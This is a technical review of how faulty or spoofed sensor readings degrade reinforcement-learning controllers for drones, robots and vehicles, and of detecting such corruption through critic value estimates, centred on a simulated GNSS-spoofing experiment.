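# How Corrupted Observations Affect Trained Reinforcement-Learning Controllers, and How the Corruption Can Be Detected

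## How an actor-critic controller works and where false readings enter

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a physical or simulated system, called the plant, and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the controller's parameters so that it earns higher scores. Researchers have trained controllers for drones, walking robots and wheeled vehicles this way.

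An actor-critic controller has no information about the plant beyond its sensor readings. If a reading is false because a sensor has failed or someone has tampered with the signal, the controller produces an action suited to a state the plant is not in. Researchers study how corrupted observations affect the plant and whether an alarm can detect the corruption in time.

### A vehicle steering to a target

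A small vehicle might, for example, have to reach a marked point and stay there. Its true state $s_t$ at time step $t$ is its actual position, heading and speed. The reading $o_t$, often called an observation in the literature, is what the sensors report about that state. The controller, also called the policy or the actor, is a function that turns each reading into an action $a_t$, here a steering angle and a throttle setting. Each action is followed by a reward $r_t$, such as minus the distance to the target in metres.

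*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) uses a similar task, in which a floating platform starts at a random point within 3 m of a fixed goal and must hold its position to within 5 cm for 50 steps. Each reading contains 15 numbers, which cover the goal's relative position and orientation and the platform's velocity and rate of turn.

The controller should do well over the whole trip, so training aims at the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

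$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the vehicle starts 3 m out and covers one metre per step. Its rewards are −3, −2, −1 and then zeros, and its return is −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −5.61.

The critic is a second function, trained beside the actor, that estimates the return before it happens. It comes in two forms:

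$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s].$$

$Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on, while $V$ leaves the first action to the policy as well. A perfect critic for the vehicle has $V = -5.61$ at 3 m and $V = -2.9$ at 2 m. The two values fit together: the reward of −3, plus 0.9 times −2.9, is again −5.61. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far any single step departs from this consistency:

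$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

or, for a critic of the other form, $r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)$. If a gust holds the vehicle at 3 m for one step, the TD error for that step is −3 − 5.05 + 5.61, or about −2.4. An accurate critic still makes such errors, but under the conditions of its training they average out to zero.

Three training methods are common in this literature. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which stores past transitions in a buffer, trains the critic to reduce its squared TD error on samples from that buffer, and adjusts the actor to raise the critic's output. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which also learns from stored transitions, but its actor samples actions from a learned distribution,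 and its objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which collects fresh data with the current actor, uses a learned $V$ to estimate whether each action turned out better than expected, and clips its objective so that large changes to the action probabilities in one update bring little extra gain.

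How the critic can be used as a monitor depends on the algorithm. DDPG's critic takes both the reading and the action as input, whereas PPO's takes only the reading. SAC's values include the expected bonus for randomness, so they should differ from the plain sum of rewards even when the system is working correctly.

After training, the actor can run without the critic. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained the critic on the simulator's complete state and the actor on camera images, then put only the actor on the robot. That critic could not have run on the robot unmodified, because its input exists only in the simulator. A critic that takes the same readings as the actor can keep running after training, which adds one calculation per step. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) keeps the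 critic running in a simulated drone, and the critic's value estimates stayed low after a spoofing attack on the drone's satellite positioning.

### What the controller met in training

The actor and the critic are not guaranteed to behave sensibly outside the training distribution, which is the set of readings, actions and transitions that occurred in training, together with how often each occurred. The policy itself determines much of this distribution. Haarnoja and colleagues write $\rho_\pi(s_t, a_t)$ for the distribution of states and actions that a policy $\pi$ produces. A vehicle that always starts within 3 m of the target and drives towards it will hardly ever produce the reading "40 m away". Such a reading is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning rare or absent in training. A transition can be OOD even when each reading in it is ordinary. For example, the vehicle is often two metres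 from the target and often at full speed, but in training it would never have spent ten steps at full speed with its position unchanged.

Whether a reading is out-of-distribution (OOD) does not determine whether it is false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that traffic patterns and user populations change over time, so valid readings can stop resembling the training data. A false reading can also resemble the training data, as when a position sensor that is off by one metre reports 2 m instead of 3 m.

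### The ways a reading goes wrong

Here $x_t$ is the reading that a working, untampered sensor would give at time $t$, and $o_t$ is the reading the controller receives. The common corruptions can then be written as short formulas.

| Corruption | Formula | The vehicle's position sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | $o_t = x_t + n_t$, with $n_t$ random | The position jitters around the real one |
| Constant bias | $o_t = x_t + b$ | The position is always 1 m too far east |
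| Drift | $o_t = x_t + k(t - t_0)$ | The error grows by a centimetre per step from $t_0$ on |
| Stuck value | $o_t = c$ | The position freezes while the vehicle moves |
| Dropout | $o_t = m_t x_t$, with $m_t$ 0 or 1 | The reading falls to zero when the signal is lost |
| Delay | $o_t = x_{t-\tau}$ | The position is the one from $\tau$ steps ago |
| Adversary's choice within a limit | $o_t = \nu(x_t)$, with $\lVert \nu(x_t) - x_t \rVert \le \varepsilon$ | Whichever position within $\varepsilon$ of the real one does the most harm |

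Other papers group the faults differently. Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), who present *Tureis*, a fault detector for smart homes, add spikes and single outliers. They note that a stuck value can lie inside the sensor's normal range, so a simple range check would miss it. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) models several faults of a wheel-speed sensor with one mixture, $\omega = (1-\epsilon)\,\omega_{\text{actual}} + \epsilon\,\omega_{\text{sat}}$. At $\epsilon = 1$, the reading no longer depends on the actual speed, and the sensor gives a stuck value or, if $\omega_{\text{sat}} = 0$, no signal. With $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and $\omega_{\text{sat}} = 0$, the sensor under-reports the speed.

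Any of these false readings can matter even when the error is small. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) reports that a bias of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) in the gyroscope that measures turning kept a four-legged robot from walking in all 16 episodes. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a fixed shift in the readings left simulated ant-like robots unable to move while their controllers' parameters stayed frozen.

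When a sensor drops out, many systems fill the missing reading with zero. If the reading is a vehicle's distance to its target, a zero falsely indicates that the vehicle has arrived. The textbook's remedy is to pass the controller three things, $o_t = [z_t, \Delta_t, m_t]$: the measurement, its age, and a flag for whether it is valid. *MEMBOT* (2025) finds that only a limited number of studies of learned robot control have made sensor dropout their main experimental subject, so there is less evidence on it than the frequency of the fault would suggest.

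Delay can also occur without any broken part, when the onboard computer processes images too slowly and the controller has to reuse the last one. The vehicle controller in *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) was trained at 20 images a second. It still completed the track at 4 and 2 images a second, but failed near the second corner at 1. The delay in an experiment can also differ from the one requested. *Alpha* (2026), a test suite for robot arms directed by a language model, requested lags of roughly 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but its buffer of past scenes was too short to supply them, so every run had the same 2.5 cm of staleness.

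The same formula can describe an unintended fault or a deliberate attack. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models satellite-position spoofing of a drone as a constant offset in the receiver's range measurements, so the attack appears in the data as a constant bias. The attacker needs no access to the controller but has to keep the offset small enough not to trip the receiver's own integrity check. An attack differs from a fault because the adversary can choose the corruption, and *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes this choice as a search over all functions that stay within $\varepsilon$ of the true state for the one that gives the controller the lowest expected reward.

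Sensor-fault benchmarks from outside control are only a partial guide to how faults affect controllers. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) injects eight kinds of fault into the input of forecasting models at graded severities. The most damaging faults were mostly noise and other distortions of value in two datasets, and stuck or missing data in the other two. The benchmark deliberately leaves out closed-loop effects, such as a bad steering command moving the vehicle, which do not arise when a model forecasts air pollution.

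### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave the closed-loop case its standard formal model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Reinforcement learning usually describes its problem as a Markov decision process: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that say where the plant goes next. The state-adversarial version adds a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state with an altered one, and a set $B(s)$ of the alterations allowed at each state. One time step then runs as follows:

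$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The controller acts on the altered reading, and the plant moves from the true state. The expected return under corruption, $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}$, obeys a consistency equation of its own with the same split in it:

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big].$$

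In the earlier example, suppose the vehicle is 3 m from its target and a bias makes every distance read 1 m too short. The controller receives a reading of 2 m, drives two steps and stops permanently, 1 m short of the target. The return from the true state is −12.9, but the critic receives the same false reading and outputs −2.9.

Older models do not capture this. In a partially observable decision process, fixed probabilities tie readings to states, which leaves no room for someone who picks the worst reading each time. A robust decision process changes the plant's behaviour, for instance its mass or friction, but lets the controller see the true state. How much the altered reading can matter is clear from a three-state example in which Zhang and colleagues let the adversary swap readings: the policy that is best under honest readings earns nothing, while one that acts at random still collects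 reward. (They also bound the return that an adversary can take away from a given policy.)

The model's analysis assumes that $\nu$ depends only on the current state and does not change over time. A constant bias fits this assumption, but drift violates it because the error depends on time, and delay violates it because the reading depends on an earlier state. The rewards in the equation also come from the true state, whereas the onboard computer of a real vehicle may have to calculate them from sensor readings. Spoofed GPS coordinates would then falsify the reward too, as Huang and Zhu (2019) point out in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, so every term in a TD error computed on board can be wrong.

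Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish attacks that poison a model's training data from attacks that alter its inputs once it is in use. Huang and Zhu study the first kind. They show that if an attacker falsifies the costs consistently and within bounds, a standard learning algorithm still converges, and under some conditions it converges to the policy the attacker wanted. The false data affect the learned parameters, so the critic's baseline for normal operation is corrupt from the start. When corruption begins only in use, as with the spoofed drone, the parameters are sound and frozen and only the inputs are false, so operation before the attack provides a clean baseline for comparison.

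### How to judge an alarm

An alarm turns some signal, such as a drop in the value estimate, into a score at each time step and goes off when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is one that goes off when the readings are uncorrupted. A miss is a corruption that never sets off the alarm. The detection delay is the time from the start of the corruption to the alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leads to more misses and longer delays, so a figure for any one of these is of little use without the others. Rates per time step can also make a detector look better than it is. A false-alarm probability of 0.1% per step comes to 72 false alarms an hour on a controller that acts 20 times a second.

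Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detection scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly picked corrupted case scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss some corrupted cases. If nine tenths of the corrupted cases score above every clean case and the remaining tenth score below every clean case, the AUROC is 0.9, but no threshold catches that last tenth without also flagging all the clean data. AUROC also doesn't measure detection delay.

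Some papers instead use the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of faults that were caught. F1 does depend on the threshold and on how common faults are in the test data. Borhani and colleagues report both F1 and the time taken to locate the faulty sensor. Their detector beat another, Anomaly Transformer, by 21% on F1 but took almost three times as long to find the fault. They describe its speed as "minute-scale", which may be fast enough for a heating system, but a vehicle three metres from its target would stop in the wrong place long before the fault was found.

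## How false readings change actions and move the plant into unfamiliar states

A false reading changes the controller's next action, which changes the plant's state. The sensors then measure this new state, so the next reading carries the effects of the error back to the controller. As this loop repeats, the errors can cancel out, settle at a fixed size or grow.

### The loop, step by step

A one-dimensional version of the vehicle is enough to produce all three outcomes. Let $d_t$ be its true distance from the target in metres, negative once it has driven past. At every step, the controller moves the vehicle by a fifth of the reported distance. If the sensor adds an error $e_t$, one turn of the loop is

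$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.2\,(d_t + e_t) = 0.8\,d_t - 0.2\,e_t.$$

The sensor reports $d_t + e_t$, the controller outputs the action that suits that distance, and the vehicle moves from $d_t$, where it really is. With a working sensor, $e_t$ is zero and the remaining distance shrinks by a fifth per step. The common corruptions lead to very different places:

| Corruption | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
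| Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ | Wanders around the target with a spread of about $\sigma/3$ |
| Constant bias $b$ | Settles at $-b$, so a distance that reads 1 m too short leaves it 1 m short |
| Drift of 1 cm per step | Ends up leaving the target at 1 cm per step |
| Stuck at 2 m | Moves 0.4 m at every step; starting 2 m out, it is 18 m past the target after 50 steps |
| Dropout filled with zero | Stops where it is until the signal returns |
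| Delay | Settles on the target if the delay is 7 steps or less; from 8 steps on, it swings past the target by ever larger amounts |

Random errors push the vehicle in different directions and feedback corrects it, but a bias pushes it the same way at every step. Feedback doesn't remove the bias because it brings the *reported* distance to zero, rather than the true distance. A more cautious controller, which moves by a tenth of the reported distance, would average out more of the noise but would still stop in the same wrong place under a bias.

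This makes it risky to judge a controller by altering one reading and measuring how far the action changes. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, compared that kind of test with full runs. The controllers were neural networks for simulated robot arms, and they learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Their training data contained noisy object positions, so they learned to rely partly on the arm's own posture, which indicates where the object is because human demonstrators steer towards it. The weight they gave to the position reading followed the formula

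$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the noise in the reading and $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the error in the position that the network infers from posture. One group of networks had $w = 0.25$. For these, a reading that is 10 mm off should shift the inferred position by only 2.5 mm.

That holds for a single step from a recorded human posture. In a full run, the network's own earlier actions have produced the posture. The arm moves slightly towards the false position, its new posture then points there too, and the next action takes it further. Until the gripper touches something, the network gets exactly the inputs it would get if the object really were 10 mm to the side. In all 15 of the networks that met the study's entry conditions, the arm's aim moved by more than $w$ times the offset. Malili had also predicted that every arm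 would follow the offset completely, but only 8 did. The protection therefore weakens in full runs, though it does not always disappear.

### Three ways out of the training distribution

Sometimes the reading itself is implausible, such as a distance of 40 m for the vehicle, or a black image for a controller that has only received images from a working camera. The network still outputs an action, but training never tested whether that action is sensible.

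Other readings are ordinary individually but unusual in their combination or order. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compares the two cases on a real robot arm that places a block in a bowl. One camera views the scene and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. In each faulty trial, one of them goes black or freezes from the start. A frozen image looks normal by itself, but as the arm moves, the image stops matching the other camera's view, and no clean demonstration contains that mismatch.

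The readings can also look ordinary while the true state becomes unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are shifted to one side, the car hits a wall while its readings match a normal route and speed. A more accurate network would not prevent the crash, because the network's inputs are within the range it was trained on and its actions suit the reported position.

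A single fault can have more than one of these effects. When the position sensor sticks at 2 m, each reading is similar to those in training, but a run of fifty identical readings is not. The vehicle is also 18 m past the target, which it never overshot in training.

A controller may still fail after the sensor works again, because the plant can be in a state that the controller has never encountered. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) tested this kind of recovery in robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The experiment locked one of the robot's joints for a number of steps, then released it and let the controller continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the controller completed the task. A locked joint is a fault in the plant rather than a false reading, but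 in both cases the controller has to recover from a state outside its normal course.

### How much return a changed action can cost

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the return that an adversary can take away by altering the readings. In the notation of the state-adversarial process, where $B(s)$ is the set of readings the adversary may report in state $s$ and $\nu^*$ is the most damaging adversary,

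$$\max_{s}\big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\} \;\le\; C \,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big),$$

$$C = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

The left side is the largest loss of expected return from any true state. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the controller's action distributions under the unaltered and altered readings. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions, and it runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no actions in common. If no permitted reading changes the action distribution much, the loss must be small.

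The theorem's weakness is its large constant, $C$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900 and $C$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. But the return always lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so an adversary can reduce it by at most 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore adds information only when the total variation distance is below 200/19,802, or about 1%. For a controller that draws a single action from a normal distribution of fixed width, this requires that no permitted reading shift the average action by more than about 2.5% of one standard deviation. DDPG's actor always outputs the same action for the same reading, so two readings that lead to even slightly different actions are at distance 1. For such a controller, the bound gives no information if the adversary can change any action.

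The constant is large because the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice. A wrong action affects which states the plant visits from then on, and each of those states affects the reward. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't account for a plant that tends to return to its course. A shorter horizon helps somewhat. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the constant is 182 and the trivial limit is 20, so the bound is informative only at distances below about 11%.

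Nobody could certify a real controller with these numbers. The theorem is more useful as a guide to training, because it limits the loss based on how much the action distribution changes between neighbouring readings, and an algorithm can reduce that change. A large loss is ruled out when the change is small, but a large change may cause no loss if the plant tolerates the different actions.

### Why an exact policy can also be fragile

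Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested whether these effects depend on neural networks, whose output can change sharply after tiny changes in the input. They used an agent without a network, which moves through a grid of cells towards a target worth +1, past traps worth −1 each. A table stores the best action for every cell, computed exactly by a standard planning method. With accurate readings, the agent reaches the target.

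The adversary may then report one of the four adjacent cells in place of the true one. Under the most damaging choice, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap, and its total undiscounted reward falls without limit. The table contains no approximation error that could explain this. It is vulnerable because it was optimized for accurate readings. Suppose the best move in one cell is to step right, but stepping right from the cell below leads into a trap. An agent in the lower cell that receives the upper cell's coordinates steps into the trap. When readings are accurate, passing right beside a trap does not reduce the reward, so the planning method does not favor paths that keep a safe distance.

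A smoother network would therefore solve only part of the problem. In the same grid, a policy that also used past readings and actions found a safer path under the same adversary, because that history narrows down where the agent can actually be.

The paper also gives a method for finding the most damaging adversary. When the controller is frozen, the adversary can treat the controller and the plant together as an ordinary decision process. Its action is the reading it reports, and its reward is the negative of the controller's reward. Anyone who can run the controller can therefore train an adversary by standard reinforcement learning, without access to the controller's parameters. Zhang and colleagues did this with two simulated running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. An earlier strong attack had stopped the robots and cut their reward to less than a tenth of normal. The trained adversary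 made them run in the opposite direction, which earned a large negative reward.

### Controllers that failed

Corrupted readings can cause serious damage even without an adversary. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues trained walking and swimming controllers in five simulated tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. They then corrupted a single entry in the readings by adding noise to it, setting it to zero, or setting it to a constant of 5. SAC had been the best method on most tasks with clean readings, but its performance fell rapidly under each kind of corruption. PPO was more robust but also lost performance.

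The robots hardly needed the corrupted sensor. The same paper includes a controller that uses no sensors and moves the joints in fixed rhythms. It did about as well as PPO did with clean readings, and sensor faults could not affect it. After retraining with noise on the corrupted sensor, SAC learned to ignore that input and coped much better with the noise. The original SAC controller depended on an input with almost no useful information, and nothing in its training on clean readings penalised that dependence.

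Training with noise isn't always harmless. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even mild noise added to the readings while SAC was learning strongly impaired it on two difficult tasks, running on four legs and walking as a humanoid. The paper cites earlier evidence that the same noise does far less harm when it appears only after training.

A more recent failure comes from simulated cancer treatment. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, wrote a rule-based dosing controller (the "teacher") and trained a neural network with the same architecture as a SAC actor to imitate it from 500 treatment episodes. A cure requires 200 consecutive days with the tumour below 5% of its maximum size and drug-resistant cells in the minority. With accurate readings, both the teacher and the network cured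 every simulated patient.

The researchers then added random noise to the readings and ran 20 episodes at each level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Teacher | Neural copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% cured | 5% cured |
| 0.10 | 100% cured | 0% cured |
| 0.20 | 90% cured | 0% cured |

The copy's 5% is one patient out of 20, so that figure is imprecise, but a gap of 19 patients isn't chance. The noise was also modest. The controllers receive cell counts as base-10 logarithms, so an error of 0.05 is about 12% of the count.

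Another experiment in the paper helps separate the effect of false readings from that of unfamiliar states. The researchers kept the readings accurate but made the delivered dose vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 20% of the prescribed dose. The copy then cured 40% at best. Its demonstrations came from the teacher's successful treatments, so it did poorly once random doses had moved the tumour off the course those treatments followed, even with accurate readings. Noisy readings also make the dose vary, and they hide the tumour's true state as well.

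### Controllers that held up

Sensor errors had little effect on other controllers. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained SAC to fly a simulated Cessna Citation jet with ideal sensors. They then added vertical gusts and the noise and bias measured on the real aircraft's instruments. The flight stayed stable and the tracking errors were similar to those with ideal sensors, though the control signals became slightly noisy.

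These errors were tiny. The bias on the aircraft's rates of turn was 0.00003 radians per second, ten thousand times smaller than the gyroscope bias of 0.3 that kept a four-legged robot from walking. The controller's design also limits the effect of a single bad reading, because at each of its 100 steps per second it can move a control surface by no more than a hundredth of the actuator's limits. This would not protect against a lasting bias. The researchers could also choose a good controller from their training runs, only 26% of which met their accuracy threshold. The result shows that a well-trained controller can tolerate ordinary instrument error, but not how it would respond to a failed or spoofed sensor.

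The noise in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* was far larger. There, Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020) trained a controller with a variant of PPO to reduce the drag on a simulated cylinder in a stream of air. It reads 12 pressure sensors behind the cylinder and blows or sucks air through two small jets. Training used clean readings. The noise level in the test is the standard deviation as a share of the average pressure:

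| Noise level | Drag reduction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.2% |
| 1 | 13.1% |

At a noise level of 0.1, the drag reduction barely changed, even though the noise was already more than five times as large as the pressure variations that the controller responds to. Paris and colleagues attribute this to feedback, which corrects a wrong action at the next step before errors can build up. They suggest that it also helped that the errors were independent from one measurement to the next. The controller also had more sensors than it needed, since five well-placed ones gave nearly the same drag reduction.

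Not all flow controllers tolerate noise, though. *Hypersonic Flow Control* (2026) trained a controller to use small jets to keep a very fast aircraft's air intake working. The researchers tested it in flow conditions that were absent from training, first with clean pressure readings and then with 5% and 10% noise, and found that it was sensitive to the noise. Because the flow conditions were new, the test can't show whether the same noise would have mattered in familiar ones.

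All of these sensor tests took place in simulation, which can overstate how well a controller works on a real machine. When Raffin and colleagues moved a SAC controller from simulation to a real four-legged robot, without any deliberate sensor fault, its speed fell from 0.81 metres per second to 0.04. The speed of the controller with fixed rhythms fell only from 0.55 to 0.36. A controller that slows as much as the SAC controller did on working hardware is unlikely to cope well with a faulty sensor.

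### What separates the two groups

The comparison between the jet and the four-legged robot suggests that the size of the error partly determines whether a controller fails. Size can't be the only factor, because the cylinder controller withstood noise much larger than its signal, while the tumour controller failed at 0.05.

Whether the error persists also matters. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, trained a robot hand by reinforcement learning to fit two objects together, for example a plunger into a syringe. The controller works on a real hand, but they used simulation to test its tolerance for errors. In training, the noise in the object positions had a standard deviation of 1 cm. At 3 cm, the performance score was still above 60%. They then added a constant offset to the noise, as a misaligned camera would. With the larger offsets, the controller scored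 lower on the syringe task than one that receives no object positions.

Averaging explains much of this difference. In another flow-control task, *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) placed a filter between noisy sensors and an already trained controller, which needed no retraining. At each step the filter predicts the next reading from its previous estimate and the last action, then gives the new measurement a weight of one tenth. The filtered controller's average cost was 74.92, against 71.93 for a comparison controller trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG. The difference was within the 10% margin the researchers had set beforehand. Such a filter would not remove a constant bias in any quantity where an error doesn't fade by itself, such as a vehicle's position. The estimate would move a tenth of the remaining distance towards the false value at each step, absorbing 65% of the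 bias within 10 steps and 88% within 20.

But the tumour controller failed under random noise with no bias, so independence between errors doesn't always prevent failure either. That task leaves much less room for error than drag reduction, where a poor action only slightly reduces efficiency. The teacher's maintenance dose holds the drug-sensitive cells at 4 to 5% of the tumour's maximum size, just under the 5% limit, and a single day above the limit restarts the 200-day count.

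The teacher succeeded with the same patients and the same noise, so the task's small margin for error doesn't explain why the copy did worse. The two controllers differ in how they turn readings into doses. The teacher follows a few coarse rules. It waits until the resistant cells fall below a threshold, gives the full dose while the predicted toxicity allows it, and then holds a fixed dose, returning to the full dose if the tumour approaches the limit. A small error rarely changes which rule applies. The copy matched the teacher on clean data, but that data barely constrained its output for slightly different readings. SAC's dependence on a useless sensor is a similar case, because retraining removed most of its sensitivity to noise while the robot and the task stayed the same. In both studies, performance on clean readings didn't show how sensitive a controller was to noise.

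## A drone experiment in which the value estimates fell and stayed low

The critic's value estimates might warn an operator when a controller's readings become false. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Deepak Kumar Panda and Weisi Guo tested this idea on a simulated drone. They falsified the drone's satellite position readings in mid-flight, recorded the critic's value estimate at every step, and used a statistical method to turn that record into an alarm.

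### The flight task

The drone has to reach a fixed goal while avoiding one moving obstacle. It finds its position with a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), the type of system that includes GPS. The receiver measures a "pseudorange" to each satellite $i$:

$$\kappa_i = \lVert P - S_i \rVert + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $P$ is the drone's position, $S_i$ is the satellite's position, $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock expressed as a distance, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The receiver must solve for three coordinates and the clock error. It starts from a guess, calculates the pseudoranges it implies, and corrects the guess using the differences between the calculated and measured pseudoranges. Repeating this a few times gives the position.

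The controller's reading contains the vector from the drone to the goal, a term that depends on the distance to the obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. The obstacle broadcasts its position by radio, but the distance also depends on the drone's GNSS position. A false GNSS position therefore corrupts both the goal vector and the distance term.

The action consists of three numbers, which set how strongly the obstacle repels the drone, how strongly the drone slides around it, and the angle of that sideways motion. A fixed formula combines these with a pull towards the goal to produce the drone's movement.

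The reward at each step adds up the terms that apply:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step | Minus the distance to the goal, as a fraction of the distance at the start |
| Within the success distance of the goal | +3 |
| Inside the obstacle's radius | −1 at the edge, falling to −2 at the centre |
| Less than 0.4 m outside that radius | −0.3 at the outer edge, and lower closer in |

Away from the obstacle, a drone at its starting distance receives −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at that distance forever would give a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. A drone about to arrive has a return of about +3 if the flight ends on arrival. An accurate critic's output should therefore rise during a successful flight.

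Panda and Guo trained the controller with DDPG for 200 flights of up to 500 steps each. The controller acted at random for the first 30 flights. Its reward then improved and became fairly stable. DDPG already trains a critic, so the monitor did not need a separate network.

### From a drift to a stuck value

The attack starts at $t = 100$ seconds. From then on, the receiver calculates a mixture of the true position $P_t$ and a position chosen by the attacker:

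$$P_t^{\text{spoof}} = (1-\alpha_t)\,P_t + \alpha_t\,P^{\text{target}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \min\!\left(1, \frac{t - t_{\text{start}}}{T_{\text{drift}}}\right).$$

The target was the point (0, 0, 0), and the drift lasted 50 steps. After 25 steps, the reported position was halfway between the drone and the target. After 50 steps, $\alpha_t$ was 1 and the receiver reported (0, 0, 0) wherever the drone was, so the drift had become a stuck value.

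Panda and Guo assume the attacker is close to the drone and transmits from several points, at slightly higher power than the real satellite signals. The false pseudoranges all fit the same false position, so the receiver can't detect the attack by checking them against each other. In the simulation, the false signals also match the real ones in strength, phase and delay.

The attack is gradual, but the final error is probably large. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, which Panda and Guo wrote with Adolfo Perrusquía, describes a similar task in which training flights start near (0, 2, 5) and end at (10, 10, 5.5), about 12.8 units away. If the detection experiment used the same layout, a drone halfway to the goal when the drift ended would be 9.4 units from its reported position, almost three quarters of the length of the trip.

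### What the value estimates did

In normal flights, the critic's value estimates rose gradually towards zero as the drone approached the goal. In the attacked flights, the estimates stayed low after $t = 100$ and the drone did not complete its mission. Panda and Guo describe the result as an emergency landing. They also found that the distribution of the value estimates clearly shifted towards lower values after the attack began.

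They write that the estimates under attack were "failing to converge". In reinforcement learning, convergence usually refers to training, but the critic had already finished training, so the phrase here describes the sequence of value estimates within one flight.

Normal value estimates also change during a flight, which complicates the before-and-after comparison. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, deals with this problem by comparing scores from corrupted flights with scores from clean flights at the same time steps. This normal change doesn't explain the drop in the drone's estimates. Normal estimates rise as the drone progresses towards its goal, so they would have shifted the later distribution upwards.

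The value estimate fell in this experiment because the reported position moved away from the goal. In the layout of the related paper, (0, 0, 0) is 15.2 units from the goal, farther than the starting point. Panda and Guo interpret the lower values as a reduction in the controller's "trust" in its evaluations, but an estimate of future reward doesn't measure whether a reading is reliable. A drone that has just taken off also has a low value estimate, even if every reading is correct, because it still has a long way to fly.

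The value estimates also stayed low in large part because of how the attack was designed. Once the reported position reaches (0, 0, 0), only the parts of the reading about the obstacle can still change. The reading never shows the drone getting closer to the goal, so little can raise the value estimate again. The lasting fall is therefore weak evidence of how long other corruptions would keep value estimates low.

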